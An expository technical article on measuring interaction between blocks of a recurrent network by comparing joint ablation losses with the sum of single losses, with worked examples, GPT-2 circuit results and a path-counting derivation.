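# Non-additive joint ablation effects as evidence of interaction between blocks of a recurrent network

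## Recurrent networks, blocks and ablation

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks for text, speech and other time series, and neuroscientists use them as small models of brain circuits. Researchers in both fields often want to know whether a trained network contains parts that do separate jobs. To test this, they can disable one part and record how far performance falls, do the same with a second part, and then disable both together. If the parts contribute separately, the joint fall should equal the sum of the two single falls. If it does not, the effects are non-additive, which is evidence that the parts interact. Recurrence complicates this inference because each part normally feeds its activity back into the rest of the network at every step.

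### The recurrent update

At time step t the network receives an input x(t). From that input and its previous state it computes a new hidden state h(t), a list of numbers with one entry for each unit:

h(t) = F(h(t-1), x(t))

The function F is the same at every step. A readout then turns the hidden state into an output, either at every step or only at the last one, which has the number T. In the simplest recurrent networks F is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

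h(t) = tanh(W h(t-1) + U x(t) + b)

Here W holds the recurrent weights, U holds the input weights and b is a list of constants. The function tanh maps each entry to a value between -1 and 1. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) have a more complex F, with gates that control how much old content each unit keeps, but they fit the same general form if h(t) includes their memory cells.

Writing out the update for each step in turn "unrolls" the network. For three steps the result is

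h(3) = F(F(F(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3))

and the loop has gone. Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, describes the unrolled network as a feedforward network whose layers share their parameters across time steps. A unit in the original network therefore appears T times in the unrolled one, each time with the same weights. As a set of Stanford lecture slides, *RNNs and LSTMs*, points out, the hidden layer at step t influences the output at t and also the hidden layer at t+1, and through it the later outputs. Anyone who disables a unit must therefore decide which of its T copies to disable. The usual choice is all of them. The alternative is to disable the unit at a single step s and let it recover afterwards.

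### Blocks

A block is a fixed group of units, or a subspace of the hidden state, that the analyst treats as one part of the network. "Fixed" means that the same units or directions belong to the block at every time step and for every input. Suppose that every unit belongs to block A or block B, and that the analyst lists the units of A first. The recurrent weight matrix W then falls into four sub-matrices:

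| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| into A | W_AA | W_AB |
| into B | W_BA | W_BB |

The sub-matrices on the diagonal hold the connections inside each block, and those off the diagonal hold the connections between blocks. The update for block A becomes

h_A(t) = tanh(W_AA h_A(t-1) + W_AB h_B(t-1) + U_A x(t) + b_A)

and the update for block B has the same form with the letters exchanged. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used an update of this kind for two densely connected sub-networks with only sparse weights between them. *REMI* (2025), a model of two brain regions involved in memory and navigation, has the same layout. In an ordinary stack of two recurrent layers, one of the off-diagonal sub-matrices is zero, because the second layer sends nothing back to the first.

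If both off-diagonal sub-matrices are zero, neither block's state can affect the other's. In *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) build their "RNNs of RNNs" with one matrix for the weights within sub-networks and another for the weights between them. They note that with the first matrix alone, each sub-network would evolve independently of the others.

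Blocks need not consist of whole units. For example, if two units have activities 3 and 1, their state is the sum of a shared part, (2, 2), and a difference part, (1, -1). An analyst can treat the shared direction as block A and the difference direction as block B. Removing A then leaves activities of 1 and -1, which changes both units but silences neither. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, do this on a larger scale. They learn an invertible matrix Q, multiply the hidden state by it, and divide the result into one part for each of two tasks and a residual part for everything else. At every time step, they disable a block by setting its coordinates to zero and mapping the state back with the inverse of Q. They introduced the method because a network can keep two computations in separate subspaces even when no single unit specializes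 in either. Blocks made of whole units would miss this separation.

Most networks contain more than the two blocks under study, A and B. The rest of the network, the residual, keeps running whatever the analyst does to those blocks.

### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a block's activity with an uninformative value while the rest of the network keeps running and all trained weights stay the same. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the aim of ablation as identifying which components are essential to a system's functioning. Ablation is an intervention in the causal sense because the analyst sets the activity instead of waiting for inputs on which it is low. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace the inner workings of neural networks, writes this as do(u = a), meaning that component u takes the value a regardless of what the network would have computed for it.

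In the two-block network, ablating A for the whole run means setting h_A(t) = a at every step. Block B then receives the constant term W_BA a instead of a signal that varies with the input. If a is zero, the term disappears, which affects the rest of the network in the same way as cutting every connection that leaves A. Some researchers model lesions by cutting connections. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, for example, sets all of a lesioned node's incoming and outgoing connections to zero.

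In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. They gave it sentence openings such as "the boys near the car" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form, "greet", than to the incorrect "greets". They then repeated the test with each unit's activation fixed at zero, one unit at a time. With a plural subject and a singular noun in between, as in this example, the intact network chose correctly in 92.0% of sentences. Without unit 776 it did so in 48.0%, a loss of 44 percentage points that left it close to chance. When the subject was singular and the noun in between plural, ablating the same unit reduced accuracy by less than 10%. The loss therefore depends on both the block ablated and the measure of performance.

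Lakretz and colleagues used zero as the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on language models, calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Common alternatives are the component's average activity, its activity on a different input, and a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible.

### Single losses, joint losses and the additive prediction

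Describing a network with several blocks requires a notation for which of them are running. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) borrowed one from game theory for experiments on yeast genes and worm neurons. They wrote v(S) for the performance of a system when the elements in the set S are intact and all others are disabled. They adopted it because most biologists had disabled one element at a time and often saw little change. In genetics, this can happen because a duplicate gene or an alternative pathway takes over.

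For two blocks there are four values to measure, all on the same trained network and the same test inputs:

| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | v(AB) | v(A) |
| A ablated | v(B) | v(none) |

The letters in the brackets name the blocks that still work, so v(B) is the performance after the ablation of A. The single losses and the joint loss are

L_A = v(AB) - v(B)

L_B = v(AB) - v(A)

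L_AB = v(AB) - v(none)

"Loss" here means a drop in performance, measured by v, where higher values are better. It does not mean the error function that a network minimizes during training, although an analyst may choose the negative of that function as v.

The value with both blocks ablated, v(none), has to be measured in its own run, like the other three values. Kaufman and colleagues follow the game-theoretic convention of setting v to zero for the empty set, but this does not suit a recurrent network because the residual units may still do part of the task. Even a network that has lost everything relevant will sometimes give correct answers by chance. On a task with ten equally likely answers, chance accuracy is 10%.

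Now suppose that each block contributes separately to performance. Block A adds an amount a whenever it is intact, block B adds an amount b whenever it is intact, and the rest of the network supplies a baseline c. Then v(AB) = a + b + c, v(A) = a + c, v(B) = b + c and v(none) = c. Subtraction gives L_A = a, L_B = b and L_AB = a + b, and therefore

L_AB = L_A + L_B

The additive prediction is that removing two blocks together lowers accuracy by the sum of their single losses. If accuracy is 90% in the intact network, 70% without block A and 80% without block B, the single losses are 20 and 10 points, so the predicted accuracy without either block is 60%. An accuracy of 45% would mean the joint loss is larger than the sum, and an accuracy of 68% would mean it is smaller.

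Some networks satisfy the prediction exactly. One example is a network that consists only of blocks A and B, with no connections between them, and whose output is a weighted sum of their final states. Setting one block to zero removes its term from the sum and leaves the other block's state unchanged at every step. Setting both to zero removes both terms, so if v is the output, the loss from ablating both blocks equals the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. The argument depends on both the lack of connections and the output being a weighted sum.

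The four-cell table is also the layout of a two-by-two factorial experiment, in which a researcher tests all four combinations of two factors with two levels each. A medical trial might give patients drug A, drug B, both or neither. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here the factors are the two ablations. The effect of ablating A is v(AB) - v(B) when B is intact and v(A) - v(none) when B is ablated. These two differences are equal exactly when the additive prediction holds, and the interaction term I is the first minus the second. An interaction in this sense is calculated from four measurements and does not by itself show whether signals passed between the blocks.

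### Structural separation and functional independence

Two blocks are structurally separate when few connections run between them. They are functionally independent when the contribution of each does not depend on the other. An analyst can determine structural separation from the weight matrix, but structural separation does not guarantee functional independence.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give structural separation a number. For two blocks of equal size with dense connections inside each, let p be the fraction of all possible connections between the blocks that exist. A standard measure of modularity is then

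Q = (1 - p) / (2(1 + p))

Q runs from 0, when every unit connects to every other, to 1/2, when no connections link the blocks. With one in ten of the possible cross-connections present, Q is about 0.41. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization in their networks at such levels, even though a Q of 0.41 looks strongly modular.

Part of the explanation is that signals in the unrolled network can take several steps to reach their destination. Suppose a single connection leads from one unit in A to one unit in B, and each block has dense connections inside. A signal from any unit in A can reach the sending unit in the first step, cross to B in the second and reach every unit of B in the third. All of A can therefore influence all of B after three steps, even though the sub-matrix W_BA has only one non-zero entry. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand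 Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) makes the same point about sparse networks in general, that a few strong connections can still produce dense routing over several steps.

Sharma and colleagues also show that the inference fails in the other direction. They trained small recurrent networks to average noisy inputs within separate groups, a task in which the groups should not mix. The recurrent weights did not show the expected blocks, and their correlation with the ideal map from inputs to outputs was only 0.24. When they summed the products of weights along all paths the sequence length allowed, the correlation rose to 0.99. Their measure leaves out the squashing function, so it shows where signals can travel but not how much the output depends on them.

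Blocks can also depend on each other without exchanging any signal. In the 2021 design by Béna and Goodman, each sub-network has its own readout, and the network gives the answer of whichever sub-network produces the largest value. Even if sub-networks A and B had no connections between them, whether the network used A's answer would still depend on B's output. Two unconnected blocks that receive the same input may also learn the same solution. Ablating either one then reduces performance only slightly, because the other still supplies the answer, but ablating both reduces it a great deal.

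A network's functional and structural separation can also differ during training. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks with a penalty on the information shared by two groups of units. The groups' activity separated before their weights did, and the final weights were only moderately modular. The researchers measured this functional separation through correlations between units. Low correlation between two groups is weaker than functional independence as defined here, since a readout can still combine uncorrelated signals so that each is useless without the other.

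## Comparing a joint ablation with the sum of two single ablations

The four runs that supply v(AB), v(A), v(B) and v(none) must differ only in which blocks the analyst ablates. If the analyst set A to zero when ablating it alone but to its average when ablating it with B, the four values would no longer come from the same two interventions.

### The interaction term

Written out in full, the interaction term I, the difference between A's effect with B intact and with B ablated, is

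I = [v(AB) - v(B)] - [v(A) - v(none)] = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(none)

It also measures how far the additive prediction fails. Substituting the definitions of the three losses gives

L_A + L_B - L_AB = [v(AB) - v(B)] + [v(AB) - v(A)] - [v(AB) - v(none)]

and after cancelling one v(AB) the right-hand side is again v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(none). In the earlier accuracy example, a joint loss of 45 points gives I = 30 - 45 = -15 points, and a joint loss of 22 points gives I = 30 - 22 = +8 points.

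The interaction term I is symmetric in A and B, so it cannot show which block depends on the other. It also describes the pair only when every other block is intact. Shapley interaction indices remove this restriction by averaging over subsets of the other blocks.

Mathematically, I is a mixed second difference. Let f(p, q) be the performance of the network, where p is 1 if A is intact and 0 if not, and q does the same for B. The difference f(1, q) - f(0, q) is the contribution of A at a given q. Subtracting its value at q = 0 from its value at q = 1 gives I. The continuous counterpart is the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope in one variable changes along the other. If the analyst can turn each block down gradually, so that p and q take every value between 0 and 1, and if f is smooth, the two are linked exactly:

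I = ∫∫ (∂²f / ∂p ∂q) dp dq, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) proves this identity for edits to two layers of a transformer, the feedforward design behind most language models. The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus once for each variable. The interaction I is therefore an average over the whole range from ablated to intact, so measuring slopes only in the intact network can miss it.

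Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same calculation to bound the interaction between one component and the signals that bypass it. For two blocks that feed a common sum, their bound becomes

|I| ≤ |d_A| · |d_B| · C

where d_A and d_B are the changes that the ablations make to what each block sends, and C is the greatest curvature of the path from the sum to the output. If that path is a straight line, C is zero and the effects add exactly. The bound assumes that ablating A leaves B's own activity unchanged, which recurrent connections usually prevent.

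### What the sign indicates

Suppose that block A extracts a signal from the input and block B passes it to the readout, and that the signal has no other route. Performance is 1 with both blocks intact and 0 otherwise. Ablating either block lowers performance by 1, and ablating both also lowers it by 1 because a single ablation already reduces it to 0. Two blocks that work in parallel produce the same results if the readout needs both of their signals. If instead each block carries a full copy of the signal and the readout needs only one, neither single ablation lowers performance, but the joint ablation lowers it by 1.

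| | v(AB) | v(A) | v(B) | v(none) | L_A + L_B | L_AB | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each block needs the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Each block can replace the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |

A positive I thus means that the joint loss is subadditive, which suggests that the blocks need each other or lie on one chain. A negative I means that the joint loss is superadditive, which suggests that one block backs up the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes these two arrangements in transformers as AND and OR circuits.

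In practice the dependence is often partial, and the size of I reflects its extent. If A contributes 3 units of performance directly and 2 more through B, and B contributes nothing of its own, then L_A = 5, L_B = 2 and L_AB = 5. I is 2, the contribution that passes through both blocks. Now suppose that A normally supplies 10 units while B is idle, but B makes up 7 of them when A is ablated. Then L_A = 3, L_B = 0 and L_AB = 10, so I is -7, and its magnitude is the amount of compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, where a later attention layer contributed more to the output after they ablated an earlier one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that experiment was about 70% of the lost contribution.

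An idle backup and a block that does nothing both have a single loss of zero. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the two can look identical in the intact network, even to an analyst who knows each component's activity, slope and single loss. A joint ablation distinguishes them. Their main test case is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", these heads help the model prefer "Mary" to "John". The model's margin in favour of the correct name was initially 2.57, and ablating the three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used the same reasoning earlier in *Ablation Studies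 in Artificial Neural Networks*, where they ablated pairs of units in a small digit classifier and took superadditive losses as a sign of redundancy.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured individual interactions in the same GPT-2 circuit. All 36 pairs that link one group of heads to the earlier heads that feed it have a positive I, of up to 0.503, as expected on a chain. The backup heads vary more. Ablating one of them causes a loss of 0.05 when the three main heads are intact and 0.31 when they are already ablated, so I is -0.26. Three others, which earlier work had found to behave much like the main heads, show almost no interaction with them, so the joint loss needs to be measured even for heads already identified as backups.

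These readings of the sign apply only when both blocks help performance. One head in the circuit pushes the model towards the wrong name, and ablating it raises the margin by 1.25. If an earlier head has already been ablated, ablating the harmful head raises the margin by only 0.62. The harmful head therefore depends on the earlier one, much as in a chain, but I is -1.25 + 0.62 = -0.63, so an analyst who looked only at the sign would mistake this dependence for backup.

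A positive I can also be misleading. *Structure is not mechanism*, a 2026 study of text and genomic models, ablated pairs of weight rows in a single layer and recorded the percentage increase in the model's error. One pair was mildly subadditive (866.6% jointly, against a sum of 986.1%) and another was superadditive (772.9% against 701.1%). For the rows r161 and r749, the joint increase was 2.1% against a sum of 289.4%. The three sums imply that ablating r161 alone increased the error by about 287% and ablating r749 alone by about 2%, so ablating r749 as well removed almost all of the increase caused by ablating r161. If the rows had formed a simple chain, the joint loss would have been close to the larger single loss. Comparing the joint loss with the larger single loss, as well as with the sum, can therefore help distinguish the two cases.

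### A worked case: the Greater-Than circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report a case with all the numbers needed to calculate I, again in GPT-2 small. This network is a transformer and runs each layer once in a fixed order, so the case illustrates the method but is not evidence about recurrent networks.

The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a sensible ending. The network gives each possible ending a score, called a logit, which it later converts into a probability. The researchers measured performance as the mean logit of the endings that are late enough minus the mean logit of the rest, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The blocks they studied were the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of the early layers, numbered from 0. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average output over similar prompts whose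 starting year ends in 01.

Ablating MLP1 lowered the measure by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. Writing m for the value in the intact network, the four runs are

| | MLP2 intact | MLP2 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| MLP1 intact | m | m - 0.517 |
| MLP1 ablated | m - 0.374 | m - 1.107 |

The unknown m cancels, and

I = 0.374 + 0.517 - 1.107 = -0.216

with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.013. The joint loss is superadditive. Ablating MLP1 costs 0.374 while MLP2 works, but 1.107 - 0.517 = 0.590 when MLP2 is out of action. The cost of ablating MLP2 rises in the same way, from 0.517 to 0.733. Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other.

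Vaidvanathan and colleagues report this result as +0.216 because they subtract the sum of the single losses from the joint loss. Gong and colleagues use the same sign convention for their pairwise term. Published interaction terms can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

Hanna and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2023, had presented the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain would make I positive for every pair it links. With the signs converted, the results for all six pairs are

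| Pair | I, replacing with the mean | I, replacing with the value from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | -0.216 | -0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | -0.134 | -0.087 |

Four pairs fit the chain. MLP2 and MLP3 do not, although MLP3 is supposed to rely on MLP2. MLP3 may both depend on MLP2 and overlap with it in function, in which case I measures only the net effect of the two relations. A value near zero, such as that for MLP1 and MLP3, therefore does not rule out a strong dependence offset by an equally strong overlap.

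### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The two columns of that table come from different replacement values. Zero ablation replaces the block's activity with zero, mean ablation with its average over a chosen set of inputs, and resample ablation with its activity on another input from such a set.

To see what each one removes, split the activity of block A on input x into its average and a deviation that depends on the input:

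h_A(x) = average + deviation(x)

As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains with this split, zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the average and puts in the deviation that belongs to a different input. The three therefore suit different questions:

- With zero ablation, the analyst is asking how well the network performs when the block sends nothing. The loss includes any constant signal on which the rest of the network relies. A unit that sits at 0.9 for every input carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero may still do damage.
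- With mean ablation, the question is how much performance depends on the way the block's activity varies between inputs.
- With resample ablation, the question is what happens when the block supplies information about the wrong input.

The choice of inputs matters for mean and resample ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant. In the Greater-Than case, the prompts with years ending in 01 have the same form as the originals, so the replacement keeps the information that a year comes next but removes the information about which endings are late enough.

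Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. McGrath and colleagues stress that mean ablation averages activations, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many replacements. Suppose that a block's activity is +1 on half of the inputs and -1 on the other half, and that the rest of the network uses only its square, which is always 1. Resampling leaves the square at 1 and does not change the network's output. Mean ablation sets the activity to its mean of 0, so the square becomes 0, a value that no input produces.

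In a recurrent network, the analyst must also decide how to replace a block's states over time. For resample ablation, one option is to copy the block's whole sequence of states from another input, which preserves how its activity unfolds. In the joint run, the states of A and B may come from the same substitute input or from two different ones. This choice may change v(none), because states from a single substitute are consistent with each other, even though they represent the wrong input, while states from two substitutes conflict.

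The choice of replacement value matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation in seven families of language model. The correlation was at least 0.988 for five families, whose mean activations were close to zero, but 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations were often further from zero. The number of components replaced may matter as well. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a 2026 study of transformers, results from the three methods differed by seven percentage points when replacing only the components of a circuit, and by thirty when replacing everything except the circuit. A joint ablation replaces more of the network than a single one, so v(none) is probably the value most sensitive to the choice of replacement value. Zero ablation may also put the network into states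 that it never reaches in normal use.

### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

Even with the interventions settled, the value of I depends on the scale on which the analyst measures performance. Take a network that chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a logit of 4 relative to the other. Each block supplies 2 of the 4, independently of the other block. The network converts a logit z into a probability by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(-z)). The same four runs then give

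| Scale | Both intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Each single loss | Joint loss | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.101 | 0.482 | -0.280 |
| Log-probability | -0.018 | -0.127 | -0.693 | 0.109 | 0.675 | -0.457 |

When each single ablation lowers the logit from 4 to 2 and the joint ablation lowers it to 0, the losses add exactly in logits, but the joint loss in probability is more than twice the sum of the single losses. This makes the blocks look like backups for each other. The difference arises because the probability curve is nearly flat at a logit of 4 and steep near 0, so the second drop of 2 reduces the probability more than the first.

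The sign of I can also flip. If the intact logit is 0 and each ablation again removes 2, the probability falls from 0.500 to 0.119 after one ablation and to 0.018 after both. I is then +0.280, so the same kind of blocks appear to depend on each other. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper on human judgments, derives the general rule from the curvature of the conversion. When two additive influences push in the same direction, the interaction is positive if all four values lie below the midpoint of the scale and negative if all four lie above it.

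Psychologists have long dealt with this problem. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which experimental conditions have additive effects on memory strength but interact when the outcome is the probability of recall. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, some order-preserving change of scale can remove an interaction if and only if the lines of the interaction graph do not cross.

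For ablations, the lines cross when removing a block lowers performance if the other block is intact but raises it if the other is ablated. The Greater-Than result has no crossing, since ablating either MLP lowers performance whether or not the other is intact. Its superadditivity was therefore found on the logit scale and could disappear on another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a crossing for the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating all the heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. The interaction term is 1.44 + 1.08 = +2.52, and no order-preserving change of scale could make these average margins additive.

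For most recurrent networks that choose between answers, logits are the best default. With a linear readout, each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so the joint effect of ablating two unconnected blocks exactly equals the sum of their single effects. This would usually not hold for the same blocks if the effects were measured in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits for a similar reason, since the components of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum. They warn that this difference can change because the correct answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's logit rose, and advise checking the two separately.

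The same issue arises in networks that output a number. Suppose the target is 4 and each block adds 2 to the output. Ablating one block leaves an output of 2 and a squared error of 4, while ablating both leaves an output of 0 and a squared error of 16. If v is negative squared error, I is 4 + 4 - 16 = -8, even though the blocks' contributions to the output are additive.

Accuracy is easy to interpret but has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a network with ten possible answers is right 90% of the time, and two single ablations lower its accuracy by 50 and 60 points. The additive prediction for the joint ablation is then -20% accuracy, which is impossible. If accuracy stops falling at the chance level of 10%, the joint loss is 80 points and I is +30, whether or not the blocks depend on each other. The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues was already close to chance after the ablation of unit 776 alone,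 which left little room for a second ablation to lower accuracy further.

Near the ceiling, the error has the opposite sign. In the example with a logit of 4, the correct answer stays ahead after either single ablation, so accuracy does not change. After both ablations, the two answers tie and accuracy falls to 50%, so I = -50 points, which wrongly suggests that the blocks back each other up. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found both extremes in GPT-2 small, which scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task and 99.5% on a copying task. The log-probability of the correct answer still responded to damage on both tasks. An analyst who mainly cares about accuracy can choose test inputs of medium difficulty and report a graded measure alongside accuracy.

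### Averaging over inputs

Most published interaction terms are averages over many inputs. Since I only adds and subtracts the four values, averaging I over inputs gives the same result as calculating it from the averaged values. Interactions of opposite sign can therefore cancel. Imagine a network that needs both blocks on half of its inputs, while on the other half either block is enough:

| | v(AB) | v(A) | v(B) | v(none) | I |
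|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that need both blocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Inputs that need either block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The averages match two blocks that each contribute 0.5 independently, although no single input fits that description.

*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) reports a similar cancellation across pairs of components. The researchers deleted pairs of internal messages in a trained model. At every stage, superadditive and subadditive pairs were equally common, so the signed interaction centred on zero. The typical magnitude of the interaction, relative to the single effects, grew from 0.7% at the first stage to 9.7% at the last, which the signed average alone would not have shown.

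Effects also vary widely between inputs in real networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how much each of the 26 heads in the name-choosing circuit restores the correct answer when the rest of the model processes a different prompt. For 22 of them, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the average effect. It is therefore safer to calculate I for each input and examine the distribution, or to average I separately for types of input defined in advance. Averaging the absolute value of I prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but random error in the four measurements inflates this average, so it should be compared with a baseline from blocks known not to interact.

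## Why ablation effects in a recurrent network fail to add up

In a network of only two blocks, ablation effects add exactly if no connections link the blocks and the output is a weighted sum of their states. Trained recurrent networks rarely meet either condition. Connections between the blocks are enough to break additivity, even in a linear network, where each unit computes a fixed weighted sum of its inputs.

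### Counting paths in a linear network

Take the simple recurrent network, drop the squashing function and the constants, and let the input arrive only at the start, as the state h(0). The update becomes

h(t) = W h(t-1)

so the state after t steps is the matrix W applied t times to h(0). The output is a weighted sum of that state.

Applying a matrix repeatedly amounts to adding up paths. A path starts at one unit at step 0, follows one connection at each step, possibly from a unit to itself, and ends at some unit at step t. The weight of a path is the product of its first unit's starting value, every connection weight along the path, and its last unit's readout weight. The output is the total weight of all paths. Inputs at later steps start further paths, which matters for the effect of sequence length but not for the argument here.

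Setting block A to zero for the whole run, including the starting state, gives every path that passes through A a weight of zero and leaves the weights of all other paths unchanged. Deleting A's rows and columns from W has the same effect. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2015) simulates ablating a worm's neurons this way, removing one row and one column of the wiring matrix for a single ablation and two of each for a double ablation.

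Now sort the paths by the blocks they visit. Let a be the total weight of the paths that visit A but not B, b the total for B but not A, m the total for paths that visit both, and r the total for paths that visit neither. The four runs give

v(AB) = a + b + m + r

v(A) = a + r

v(B) = b + r

v(none) = r

and the losses are L_A = a + m, L_B = b + m and L_AB = a + b + m. Therefore

I = L_A + L_B - L_AB = m

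The interaction term is the total weight of the paths that visit both blocks. Ablating either block removes these paths, so the sum of the single losses includes them twice, while the joint loss includes them once.

This can happen even if the blocks aren't directly connected, because a path that leaves A, passes through the residual and then enters B also counts towards m. The formula assumes that the replacement value is zero. Any other constant starts new paths from the ablated block at every step, and these change v(A), v(B) and v(none).

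In a transformer, shared paths run in only one direction. As Khemais points out, ablating an early layer can change the input to a later layer, but not the reverse. A recurrent network has no such order, because both blocks appear at every step of the unrolled network. A signal can pass back and forth between A and B as many times as the number of steps allows.

Path counting also works approximately in nonlinear networks. In *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction*, Zhang, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) trained small recurrent networks to predict how neurons in macaque visual cortex respond to images. They rewrote each network as a set of feedforward paths, with one longer path for every extra iteration. They estimated each path's weight by multiplying the gains of its components, where a gain is the size of a component's output relative to its input. Across many settings,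 the accuracy of the rewritten networks correlated at 0.88 with that of the originals. Removing the paths of any one length had very little effect, so they also removed two or three neighbouring lengths at a time. But they retrained the networks after each removal, so the remaining paths could learn the missing function. The small effects are therefore not evidence that the paths could already compensate for each other before retraining.

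### A network of two units

Let each block be a single unit. Each unit has a weight of 0.9 to itself and 0.05 to the other. Both units start at 1, and the output is the sum of their values. Ablation sets a unit to zero for the whole run.

With both units intact, their values stay equal, and each shrinks by a factor of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 per step. A unit on its own shrinks by a factor of 0.9. Hence v(AB) = 2 × 0.95^t, v(A) = v(B) = 0.9^t and v(none) = 0, which gives

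I(t) = 2(0.95^t - 0.9^t)

Listing the paths gives the same answer as the formula, 2(0.9025 - 0.81) = 0.185. There are eight paths over two steps. Two stay in one unit throughout, with a weight of 0.81 each. Four cross once, with a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 each, and two cross and return, with a weight of 0.0025 each. The six paths that visit both units have a total weight of 0.185.

| t | v(AB), equal to L_AB | v(A) and v(B), each | I | I / L_AB |
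|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.900 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.197 | 0.349 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 13 | 1.027 | 0.254 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.154 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

At t = 0 no signal has had time to cross, so the effects add exactly. I then grows as signals cross, peaks at step 13 and falls again because all activity in the network is dying out. Its share of the joint loss never stops growing, since

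I / L_AB = 1 - (0.9 / 0.95)^t

The cross-weight between the units is one-eighteenth of each unit's weight to itself, but after 13 steps half of the joint loss comes from paths that visit both units. If the cross-weight were zero, both factors would be 0.9 and I would be zero at every step.

A one-way connection is also enough. If only A sends to B, every shared path crosses exactly once, at one of t possible steps, and I(t) = 0.05 × t × 0.9^(t-1). At t = 10 this is 0.19. Ablating either unit alone gives a loss of 0.54, even though B has no influence on A. Every shared path starts in A and ends in B, so ablating either unit removes all of them.

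An extra run can recover the direction of the interaction. The analyst ablates A but forces B through the sequence of states it had in the intact network. In the original two-way example, the output at t = 10 is then 0.599, compared with 0.349 when B runs freely. The difference, 0.250, is the part of B's activity caused by A. Swapping the roles of A and B gives another 0.250, and the two differences add up to I. In the one-way example, the differences are 0.194 and zero. The split is exact only if the output is a plain sum and the network contains only the two blocks.

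Shared paths can also have negative weight. Suppose that both cross-weights are -0.05, so that each unit inhibits the other. With both intact, each shrinks by a factor of 0.85 per step, and at t = 10

I = 2(0.85^10 - 0.9^10) = -0.30

Ablating one unit causes a loss of only 0.05, but ablating both causes a loss of 0.39. The single losses are small because removing one unit also removes its inhibition of the other. This resembles backup, although neither unit holds a copy of the other's signal.

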